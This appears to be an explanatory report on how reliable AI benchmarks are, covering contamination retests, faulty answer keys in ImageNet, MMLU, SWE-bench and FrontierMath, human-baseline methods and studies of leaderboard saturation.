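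Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder for the models. To show how much the choice of images matters, they built three test sets from the same pool. In the first, an average of 73% of crowdworkers had matched each image to its label, and models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test. In another, which used the images that workers picked most often, the average was 93% and models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original. How often workers picked an image does not fully explain the drop, because they picked the original images only 71% of the time, so by that measure the originals should have been at least as hard as any of the new ones. Recht and colleagues also could not rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same number of points.

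The ImageNet leaderboard had therefore ranked the models correctly and recorded real improvement, but the scores depended heavily on which photographs the builders chose. Recht and colleagues show the size of this effect using a more lenient measure, which counts a model as right if the correct label is among its top five guesses. The best model of 2018 scored 96% on the old images and 90% on the new ones, close to the 89% that won the ImageNet competition in 2013.

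Contamination should leave a different pattern, because only some models have seen the test items. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for contamination in GSM8k, a set of school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They had people write 1,205 similar problems without using language models, and kept the new set, GSM1k, unpublished.

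The comparison depends on the two sets being equally difficult. Zhang and colleagues matched them on the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers. When shown four old problems and one new one, people identified the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones, so the new set was probably no harder.

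Zhang and colleagues tested models between April and July 2024, and some scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral scored lower on the new problems at almost every size. The strongest models, including the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models, did about equally well on both sets. Uneven drops like these are worse for a leaderboard than the nearly uniform ones on ImageNet, because they can leave a model ranked above another that solves more new problems.

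The models with large drops could also solve problems whose answers they had not memorised. Phi-2 lost 6 points on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Its GSM8k score was too high, but most of it reflected arithmetic that the model could do.

Contamination was probably only part of the cause. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on, so Zhang and colleagues compared the probability each model gave to the GSM8k problems with the size of its drop. The rank correlation was 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Two versions of Mistral's Mixtral model gave the old problems the highest and the lowest probability of any model, yet had similar drops. The developers of the Llemma models had found a few GSM8k problems in the models' training data, but the models showed little overfitting.

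Developers can also overfit to a benchmark without training on any of its questions. They may collect training problems that resemble the benchmark's questions, or save several versions of a model and release the one that scores best. Searching the training data for copies of test questions can't reveal either practice, but retesting the model on new questions can.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the strongest models' scores did not drop. Their developers may have been more careful to remove test questions from the training data, or the models may have become good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The study tested mid-2024 models on school arithmetic,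 so it does not show how much contamination inflates the scores of 2026 models, especially on harder tests where a model cannot easily work out an answer it has not seen.

### Whether the failures applied to later models

Many of the best-known failures come from models that researchers soon replaced. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) argued that NLP papers often cited these failures as if they applied to current systems. Bowman had helped create SNLI and MultiNLI, but he was not a defender of the old tests, since he also co-wrote the paper by Gururangan and colleagues that exposed the clues in those two datasets.

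His main example concerns SQuAD, a test in which a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added misleading sentences to the passages, and the score of the best system they studied fell from 81 to 39. Researchers were still citing this result in 2020 as evidence about "current deep learning systems", although by then XLNet, a 2019 model, had scored 89 on the original passages and 69 on the altered ones. The original test made both systems look more dependable than they were, but it also understated the improvement between them, which was 8 points on the original passages and 30 on the altered ones.

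Bowman attributed part of the problem to timing. He sampled ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference, and none studied a model released after summer 2019. The median gap between a model's release and its analysis was nearly three years. Anyone reviewing the literature would therefore compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. On SuperGLUE's pronoun task, for example, BERT had done slightly worse than chance, but DeBERTa scored 96%.

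This shows that BERT's failure on the task was not a permanent limit of such models, but DeBERTa may still have used shortcuts, because an ordinary benchmark score like its 96% cannot rule them out. To find out, researchers would have to test DeBERTa on the same kinds of altered questions they gave BERT. Bowman likewise recommended adapting analysis methods so that researchers can quickly rerun them on new models.

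He also proposed that anyone reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best and whether the test was designed to trick it. By these standards, the HANS result is narrow, because it covers BERT and similar or weaker models on items designed to expose a shortcut. The contrast sets are stronger evidence about the models of their time, because Gardner and colleagues used some of the best systems available and did not design the edits to fool them. Neither result can be assumed to hold for models of 2026.

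Later evidence partly supports Bowman. In the GSM1k retest, the strongest models had the smallest drops. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, report a strong positive correlation between robustness and task performance across several models and datasets. They define robustness as giving consistent answers when the input changes but its meaning does not, such as in a paraphrased question. They conclude that robustness develops once models master a task, and that models are already reliable on older tasks.

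Some of this correlation follows from arithmetic. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly in each of two wordings must answer at least 90% of them correctly in both, so it is consistent on at least that many. With 60% correct in each wording, the guaranteed overlap is only 20%. High scores in both wordings therefore guarantee high consistency, however the model finds its answers.

Consistency under paraphrase is also different from what HANS and the contrast sets measure. A model that relies on a shortcut may still answer correctly when a question is reworded without changing the correct answer. The shortcut shows up when a small edit reverses the correct answer and the model gives the same answer as before. BERT, for example, might have been highly consistent on paraphrased film reviews and still failed this way. The finding by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues is a good reason not to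 assume that current models are as brittle as BERT was, but testing whether they still rely on shortcuts would require edits that change the correct answer.

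## Audits of test answers and human baselines

The researchers who hid premises and rewrote questions mostly assumed that the original answer keys were correct. Others checked the keys of well-known benchmarks and found mistakes in all of those described below. Mistakes in a key limit scores for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. If the human baseline was measured carelessly, models can also exceed it without having caught up with people.

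### How wrong keys limit a score

Suppose a test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions and the answer key is wrong on 60 of them. A model that answers every question correctly scores 94%. A model can score higher only by giving the same wrong answer as the key on some of those 60. It may do that by luck, because it saw the key during training, or because it has picked up the habits of the people who wrote the key.

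Wrong answer keys can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose 60 questions on a 1,000-question test have wrong keys. Model A correctly answers 98% of the other 940 and never matches a wrong key, so it scores 921. Model B correctly answers only 95% of the 940, or 893, but it also matches 30 of the wrong keys, so it scores 923.

Errors in a test's answer key matter little while scores are low. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 60 of them with wrong answers in the key, and a model is marked wrong on all 60. If the model scores 50%, those questions account for 12% of its 500 apparent mistakes. If it scores 90%, they account for 60% of its 100 apparent mistakes. High-scoring models therefore have much less room to improve on such a test than their scores suggest.

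Some faults lower the highest achievable score by less than the share of questions they affect. If a question has two defensible answers, a perfect model will sometimes pick the one in the answer key. Faulty scoring can also accept wrong answers, which makes models look better than they are.

### Mislabelled pictures and exam questions

Checking every item by hand is expensive, so Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used trained models to find likely label errors. In ten common datasets of images, text and sound, they flagged items where a model strongly preferred a different label from the official one. Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a random sample of the flagged items. An official label counted as an error if fewer than three of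 the five agreed with it.

On average, the workers judged about half of the flagged labels to be wrong. The resulting error rates averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. On ImageNet, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors in 50,000 photographs, or nearly 6%.

These rates are minimums, because a model cannot flag a mistake that it shares with the answer key. To see how much the method had missed, experts reviewed 1,000 unflagged ImageNet photographs, one from each category. They spent an average of 67 seconds per label, compared with 5 seconds for the crowdworkers, and found 16% of the labels faulty. That brought the estimated share of faulty labels in the whole set to about 20%. In more than half of these newly found faults, the photograph showed both the labelled object and another one that a model had suggested.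 A perfect system would name the labelled object in some of those photographs, so its score would fall between 80% and 100%.

The ranking of 34 ImageNet models hardly changed when Northcutt and colleagues corrected or removed the errors they had confirmed. It changed a great deal on the 1,428 photographs for which the workers had agreed on a replacement label. NASNet, a large model, ranked first on these photographs by the old labels and 29th by the new ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. One explanation is that large models had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes. The reversal is probably exaggerated, because the replacement labels that the workers approved had been predicted by ResNet-50, a model from the same family as ResNet-18, and this favoured models with similar predictions.

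*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reports an audit of the MMLU exam that selected questions at random, without a filter. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each of the exam's 57 subjects, and the team estimated that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is faulty. Many of the faults arose when the benchmark's builders copied questions from other sources. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it does not include. The answer key for a logic question accepts one formula and rejects an equivalent one.

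Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 questions. The answer key was wrong on 33 of them, including one where it gave sending the American army to West Africa as the correct way to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on the original virology questions and between 86% and 93% on those without faults, so the original scores understated how well the models could answer virology questions.

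Gema and colleagues also report that removing the faulty questions changes the models' ranking. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model went from 16th place in virology to a tie for first. But only 43 sound questions remained, and all ten models were within three correct answers of one another, so the new ranking means very little.

In law and formal logic, models did as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. The team suggests that the models had memorised the answer key. In law, there may be another explanation. Some of the law questions are faulty because they do not say which country's law applies, and a model that assumes American law will still give the answer in the key.

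### Programming tests that reject working code

In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives the code of an open-source Python project and a description of a problem, and it has to write a fix. The model's fix must pass hidden tests, which come from the fix the project's developers adopted. These tests can be too strict and reject working code, or too lenient and accept broken code.

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 problems from an older set and keeping 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether the models or the tests were responsible. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found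 serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the selected problems, was a test that required details missing from the problem description. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that nobody had asked for. One set of tests covered three bugs, but the description included only one.

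The 59.4% figure covers only problems that a strong model often failed, where overly strict tests should be most common. The 82 flawed problems the engineers found make up 16.4% of the full 500. The 362 problems they did not examine may also have faults, but o3 solved them consistently, so their tests accept at least some working code. A model that solved everything except the 82 would score 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that the best model had reached.

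Models can get past a false ceiling like this one if they have seen the official solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the benchmark, and each reproduced official fixes or descriptions for some problems. OpenAI published examples but not the number of problems affected, so the extent of the contamination is unclear.

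A smaller check gave a very different estimate of how often the tests reject good code. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, maintainers of three of the software projects reviewed AI-written fixes that had failed the tests on 27 problems. They found a valid fix for only one of the 27 problems. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as about 19%. The fixes also came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the older models failed many problems because they could not solve them. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining failures comes from bad tests, as in the example of the 1,000 questions. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about the benchmark by the research institute Epoch AI, still gives the institute's earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems have errors,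 but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

METR found a bigger problem with lenient tests. Four maintainers reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the tests and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had adopted in the past, without knowing who had written each one. They accepted 68% of the human-written fixes. After adjusting for how strict they were, METR concluded that the maintainers would have merged only about half of the passing AI fixes. Their objections ranged from untidy code to a failure to solve the problem. METR points out that the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as human developers normally do, and that better prompting might remove many of the objections.

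In the same reviews, the rate at which maintainers accepted fixes rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. When METR included only models that were state of the art at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the evidence for a slower trend is weak. There is much stronger evidence that the test score is too high at any given time.

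### The replacement test and its auditors

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. In July it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. After AI agents examined these, a researcher made the final decisions and classed 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The true figure may be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

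A model can pass a task that the engineers called broken. They judged only 65.9% of the tasks sound, yet the best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 105 of the tasks they rejected. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, since they were the fault the engineers named most often in about 69 tasks. On the others, either the model met requirements that the description left out, perhaps from memory, or the engineers were too quick to call the task broken.

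The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version history, which was included in the test materials. Epoch AI deletes the later history from its copies of the SWE-bench Verified projects to prevent this.

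OpenAI sells programming models, and its audits attribute those models' failures to the tests, which is a reason for caution. However, the company was also criticising a benchmark it had built and reporting contamination in its own models. A reader's comment on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, gives some outside support for OpenAI's conclusion about the newer test. The reader had checked the whole set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's figure of 30% for broken tasks, since a task can be broken without being unsolvable.

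### Error rates that grew with each review

FrontierMath consists of several hundred mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days to solve, and most of them are unpublished. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem before it was added. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, then had a random subsample reviewed again and found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives the estimated error rate at release as 7%.

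Both figures turned out to be far too low. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people were still checking them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that by 12 June 2026 Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the set. In Tier 4, which contains the hardest problems, it corrected 12 of the original 50 and removed seven. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

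The early estimate of 7% covered fatal ambiguities and faults in the answer key or the program that checks answers, while the later figure of 42% may also include lesser errors. Still, the difference is very large, and the ImageNet estimate also more than tripled once experts looked more closely. A measured error rate depends partly on how hard the auditors searched, so a low rate from a quick review is weak evidence that a test is sound.

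Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's announcements, reports that models' scores rose after the correction but their ranking stayed much the same. Errors in ImageNet also affected models' scores much more than their ranking.

### The people behind the human scores

Whether a model has overtaken people depends on which people took the test and how they took it. For GLUE, Nangia and Bowman paid crowdworkers an average of $17 an hour for the test and $7.60 for the practice items. Workers had to get 65% of the practice items right, but the website could not stop them from changing an answer after seeing the correct one. On CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical, the crowdworkers scored 66.4, lower than the 71.3 scored by five linguistics PhD students in an earlier study.

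Unclear instructions also lowered human scores. On items where all five workers gave the same answer, people averaged 93.7 and BERT 83.5, a lead of 10.2 points compared with 6.6 on the full sample. These items were probably easier for both, but the human score rose by twice as much as BERT's. BERT did not depend on the instructions, so vague ones hurt its score less.

On QQP, the duplicate-question task, models already outscored humans when GLUE came out in 2018.

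SuperGLUE's human average of 89.8 combines results from several studies with different methods. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) collects the details for each task.

| Task | People tested | Preparation | Items | How the score was calculated | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | Non-specialists | No list of word senses | 300 | Average of individual scores | Not given |
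| MultiRC | Four native speakers | Not given | 166 | Majority vote | Not given |
| RTE | Crowdworkers | 20 practice items | 500 | Majority of five | $17.00 |
| ReCoRD | 2,257 crowdworkers | Written guidelines | Not given | Not given | $3.60 |
| BoolQ, CB, COPA, WSC | Crowdworkers | 30 practice items | 100 per task | Majority of five | $23.75 |

A majority vote of five people will usually beat a typical member of the group because it cancels out individual mistakes. The human score on WiC doesn't come from a majority vote, which may be one reason it is only 80. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay hurt the results on ReCoRD, where workers earned less than a sixth of what the best-paid group did. Nobody has tested this by paying more for the same task.

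On most tasks, people and models also answered different numbers of questions. The models answered all 3,245 BoolQ questions, but the human score of 89 comes from 100 of them, so its standard error is about three points, which is larger than DeBERTa's 1.4-point lead. On COPA, people got all 100 of their questions right, and DeBERTa scored 98.4% on the full 500. A person as accurate as DeBERTa would get 100 out of 100 about one time in five. The gaps on CB, RTE and WiC were also small enough to be due to chance.

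Sampling error on BoolQ and WiC alone gives the human average on SuperGLUE a standard error of about half a point, which is as large as DeBERTa's lead over humans in January 2021. With a different sample of questions, the human average could easily have been higher than DeBERTa's.

Errors in the answer keys also make it harder to compare models with people. In one MultiRC item about what changes an object's motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. Under the stricter of the task's two metrics, a person who sensibly treats the two alike gets no credit for the question. A WiC item asks whether "criticism" means the same thing when a senator receives it from an opponent and when a politician receives it for a controversial position, and the key's answer is no. A model may learn from the training labels to predict such answers, which a person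 could not work out by reading carefully.

Declerck and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a human baseline should say how many people took part, how they were recruited, and what their background and pay were. It should also be clear what training and guidelines they received, how many people answered each item and how the researchers combined the answers. Publishing each person's answers would let others recalculate the score, for example to compare a model with the best participant instead of the average one. Declerck and colleagues also want participants to have proper training and better pay, to mirror the effort that developers put into improving their systems.

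### Which claims of superhuman performance hold

The most defensible claims that models outperform humans are about predicting a dataset's labels. On Quora Question Pairs (QQP), the leading model of May 2019 beat briefly trained crowdworkers by 13 points on one metric and 9 on the other, far more than sampling error on 500 items could explain. The model predicted Quora's labels better than the crowdworkers did, but it wasn't necessarily better at telling whether two questions mean the same thing.

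The SuperGLUE result holds only as a statement about the leaderboard. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that a model's average had exceeded a human baseline, but that this did not mean AI had surpassed people on every task. Because the human average has sampling error, even the claim that the model exceeded it is safe only for the published numbers. Vega v2's 1.5-point lead in October 2022 is harder to attribute to chance, but it still depends on the same human scores and answer keys.

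Declerck and colleagues find no good support for the broader claim that these models understood English better than people do. They add that the evidence doesn't show that people are better either, since nobody had compared the two under fair conditions. They contrast the benchmarks, which compared models with hired non-experts who had little practice, with chess, where IBM's Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, one of the best players in the world.

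## Saturation measured across many leaderboards

Researchers have studied large collections of leaderboards to see whether a fast rise and a plateau like SuperGLUE's are usual, which two case histories cannot show. They first compared the shapes of progress curves and later measured how close together the top models score. These studies are observational. Benchmarks were not randomly assigned to be large or small, public or private, so it is hard to separate the effects of properties that tend to occur together.

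### The shapes of progress curves

Ott and colleagues took their 3,765 benchmarks from Papers With Code, with results from 2008 to mid-2021 on 947 tasks. The benchmarks used hundreds of metrics with different scales, and on some of them, such as error rates, a lower number is better. The team reversed those and then expressed each new record as a share of the benchmark's total improvement:

relative improvement = (new best score − previous best score) / (last best score − first score)

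Suppose the best scores on a test were 50%, 60%, 68% and 70%. The total improvement is 20 points, so the three steps, as fractions of that total, are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The fractions for any benchmark add up to 1.

The team looked for typical shapes among the curves with at least five records over at least a year. There were 1,079 of these from 654 benchmarks, since a benchmark with several metrics could supply several curves. The team rescaled each curve to run from 0 at the first score to 1 at the last and stretched all the curves to the same length. It then sorted them into three clusters using a self-organising map, a neural network that groups similar patterns.

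| Shape of the curve | Number of curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation, then a jump | 241 | 22% |

SuperGLUE scores plateaued early, and nearly all of their rise between 2019 and October 2022 came by January 2021. Scores on many other benchmarks also plateaued early, but on a larger number they rose steadily.

Rescaling every curve to its own last result hides how high the scores were. A test with best scores of 90%, 91%, 91.8% and 92% has the same curve as the one that went from 50% to 70%. A plateau at 70% looks the same as a plateau at 99%, so the 378 early-plateau curves mix benchmarks near their ceiling with those where progress had stalled or researchers had lost interest. Stretching the curves to the same length also hides speed, because a benchmark that levelled off after six months can look like one that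 levelled off after four years.

A later result can change the shape of the earlier curve. If a new system scores 90% on the test that had stopped at 70%, the total improvement becomes 40 points, and the steps become 0.25, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.5 of that total. The curve now looks like stagnation followed by a jump. The data end in mid-2021, so newer models have probably turned some of the plateaus into jumps.

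The five-record rule excludes the fastest cases of saturation as well as the neglected benchmarks. If the second system tested on a benchmark solved it, the benchmark has only two records and is left out of the sample. A benchmark that researchers abandoned while scores were still rising would count as steady growth, because its curve ends at the last record.

Ott and colleagues conclude that a large fraction of benchmarks quickly approached saturation. Their clusters support a weaker claim, that about a third of the curves from busy benchmarks had most of their improvement early. Their other main conclusion, that progress on benchmarks is hard to predict and comes in bursts, has better support. More than a fifth of the curves had a long flat stretch before a sharp rise, so anyone extending the trend line during the flat stretch would have missed the rise.

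Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) describes a simpler check that researchers made for the AI Index, an annual report on AI. They compared the best score on each of some 50 benchmarks with the previous year's best and found very little improvement on most. On ImageNet, the best accuracy was 91% in 2021 and only 0.1 percentage points higher in 2022. One year's gain is not enough to tell whether a benchmark has reached its ceiling, but ImageNet may well have, since experts estimate that about 20% of its labels are faulty.

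The researchers left some benchmarks with flat scores out of the AI Index because there was little to report. This is sensible in an annual report, but a historian who collected trends from such reports would over-represent benchmarks whose scores were still rising.

### An index of crowding at the top

Akhtar and colleagues wanted a single number to measure how far a benchmark had lost its ability to distinguish between the best models. They started with the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. They chose the fifth because most of the benchmarks they studied had results for only about five to seven recent, highly capable models.

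The next step is to estimate how much of the gap could be due to sampling error. If a model answers a share s of n questions correctly, the usual standard error of its score is the square root of s(1 − s)/n. Akhtar and colleagues replace n with a smaller "effective" test size, n^0.5, which is the square root of the number of questions. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest tests would have had such small standard errors that they would almost never have looked saturated. With s₁ for the top score and s₅ for the fifth, the calculation is:

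standard error of the gap = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^0.5]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the gap

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the first and fifth models have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high.

Suppose a test has 1,600 questions, and the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%. The effective test size is 40. The two variance terms are 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.0651, and their sum divided by 40 is 0.0028. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.053, so the gap of 0.02 between the two models is 0.38 standard errors. This gives an index of about 0.87, which counts as high saturation.

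With all 1,600 questions in the formula, the standard error shrinks to 0.0084. The same two-point gap is now 2.4 standard errors, and the index is about 0.003, in the lowest of the five bands Akhtar and colleagues use. The leaderboard is unchanged, so whether a two-point lead (32 questions) counts as a real difference depends on whether the formula uses n or n^0.5.

If the best model on the same test instead scores 20% and the fifth scores 18%, the standard error with the effective size of 40 is 0.088, the gap is 0.23 standard errors and the index is about 0.95. This is higher than the 0.87 for the models that scored 95% and 93%, even though the best model now gets four questions in five wrong. The index rises because s(1 − s) is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%, so the same two-point gap equals fewer standard errors when scores are closer to 50%.

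The index therefore measures how crowded the top of a leaderboard is, and a high value does not show that the scores are near the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as requiring both a crowded top and scores near the ceiling. Because reliable estimates of the ceiling are rare, they use the best observed score instead, so the leading model always meets the second condition. They acknowledge that a high index at a low score means stagnation. In slides about the study, the EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind it, gives the first version of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI as a case where models had clustered below the ceiling until an architectural breakthrough.

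SuperGLUE meets both conditions. In October 2022 its top five systems scored between 90.4 and 91.3. If we treat the benchmark as a single test, that gap gives an index above 0.9 for any test of up to about 46,000 questions, and SuperGLUE has fewer.

### How many benchmarks were saturated

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had a clear scoring procedure and a reasonably current leaderboard. They then added some from widely cited papers and others to fill gaps, for instance in languages other than English. The final 60 include GLUE and SuperGLUE.

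Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those had 0.9 or more. The 60 were well-known tests, most of which still appeared in developers' reports, so these counts do not measure the saturation rate for benchmarks in general.

The count also depends heavily on the effective test size. The table shows five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues work through as examples, with the index recalculated for the full number of questions.

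| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index with n^0.5 | Index with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | Mixed tasks, updated regularly | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | Competition mathematics | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
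| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

On Math-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Most people would call that test saturated, so an index of 0.14 seems far too low. On LiveCodeBench, a lead of 39 questions in 1,000 is well outside sampling error, so an index of 0.77 seems too high. Neither setting gives sensible values for both benchmarks. LiveBench has a high index with either setting, but its top models score about 79%, so it fits the definition of stagnation better than saturation.

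Akhtar and colleagues recalculated all 60 indices to test how sensitive the results were. Only 11 benchmarks stayed in their original band, out of five, when they used the full n, compared with 14 when they treated every test as having a single question and 29 when they compared the first model with the third instead of the fifth. They report that most benchmarks that moved went to a neighbouring band, although three of the five in the table move further with the full n.

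The order of the benchmarks, from most to least crowded, changed much less, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 between the original and recalculated indices. The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated is therefore fragile, but comparisons between groups, such as old and new benchmarks, are more dependable.

### Age and test size

Of the benchmarks released within the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 for the newest group to 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for the oldest. This trend was not statistically significant. If the groups had about 20 benchmarks each, the 12-point difference in saturation rates would have a standard error of about 15 points.

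The way the team chose benchmarks may have hidden part of a real trend. Old benchmarks that every developer had dropped because models had solved them were less likely to appear in five recent reports, so the old ones in the sample probably lasted unusually well.

Akhtar and colleagues also estimated the effects of age, test size, popularity and several other properties together in one regression. Age and test size had the most consistent associations with the index. The regression accounted for 88% of the variation between the 60 benchmarks used to estimate it. With so many properties and so few benchmarks, a close fit is easy to get and is weak evidence that the regression would accurately predict the index of a new benchmark.

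The team suggests that older benchmarks are more saturated because developers have spent longer optimising their models for a fixed target, but notes that it cannot establish the cause from its data. A simpler possible explanation is that designers choose tasks that are hard for the models of their own time, as the SuperGLUE team did with BERT. Later models would then have similar scores near the top of an old test even if nobody had optimised for it.

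The result for test size needs more caution because the formula partly guarantees it. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth 93% on two tests, one with 100 questions and the other with 10,000. The index is 0.97 for the small test and 0.70 for the large one, although the scores are identical. Large tests would have lower indices even if test size had no effect on the gaps between models. Researchers would have to compare the gaps in percentage points to find out whether models are further apart on large tests.

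Building larger tests is still sound advice because they detect smaller differences between models, as the GLUE tasks showed. But once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, adding more questions of the same kind will mostly confirm their high accuracy.

### Whether popular benchmarks saturate faster

Akhtar and colleagues found only weak evidence that popular benchmarks saturate sooner, though it would make sense if they did, since more teams compete on them and more of their questions end up in training data. Frequently cited benchmarks had higher saturation indices on average, but older benchmarks have had more time to collect citations. After the team adjusted for age, the correlation between citations and the index was 0.22, with a p-value of 0.12, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would turn up by chance about 12% of the time if there were no real relation.

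Other measures of popularity had even weaker correlations, at 0.13 for a benchmark's citation rate and 0.05 for the number of developer reports that included it. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that time matters more than popularity.

These results neither support nor refute the claim that popular benchmarks saturate faster. With 60 benchmarks, an estimate of 0.22 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.45. Nearly all the benchmarks in the sample were also already popular. Ott and colleagues found that use is extremely uneven. Among datasets with their first results in 2018, roughly the most popular fifth appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. Comparing those datasets with the rest would show any effect of popularity most clearly, but this sample leaves out most of the less popular ones.

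Another problem is that the claim is about speed, but the index describes the state of a leaderboard on one date. A direct test would record how many months after its release each benchmark became crowded, and compare popular benchmarks with less popular ones of the same age. The study has only one set of scores for each benchmark, so it can't make this comparison.

The claim is even weaker for whole areas of research. Image classification was one of the first areas where deep learning succeeded, with heavy benchmark activity from 2013, yet Ott and colleagues still found new records well into 2021. Researchers kept adding benchmarks, particularly for learning from a few examples. An area can therefore keep improving while its individual tests saturate, and a researcher who followed only one of those tests might wrongly conclude that progress in the area had stopped.

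### Hidden answers and expert authors

Akhtar and colleagues also tested several design choices that people expect to protect a benchmark from saturation, the best known of which is keeping the test private. They found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and rejected the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster.

However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show a statistically significant benefit from privacy. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for significance, because 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated and a random choice of four would include no saturated ones about 6% of the time.

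GLUE is better evidence that hiding the answers does not prevent saturation. The answers to four of its test sets had never been public, yet its leaderboard saturated within a few years, mainly because language models improved. Private questions help keep contamination out of the scores, but even trustworthy scores can fail to separate the best models.

Answer format made no clear difference. The 28 benchmarks that used closed formats such as multiple choice had similar indices and ages to the 31 that let models write their own answers. Tests built from sentence templates did not differ significantly from the others either.

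English-only benchmarks were more often saturated than multilingual ones. Akhtar and colleagues attribute this to age, because the multilingual benchmarks were 16 months younger on average. That explanation fits poorly with their own age trend, in which the average index rose by only 0.09 from the newest group to the oldest. At that rate, 16 months should account for about 0.02. Unless age has a much larger effect once other properties are held constant, it doesn't fully explain the difference between the two kinds of benchmark. Models may also still be weaker in languages with less training data.

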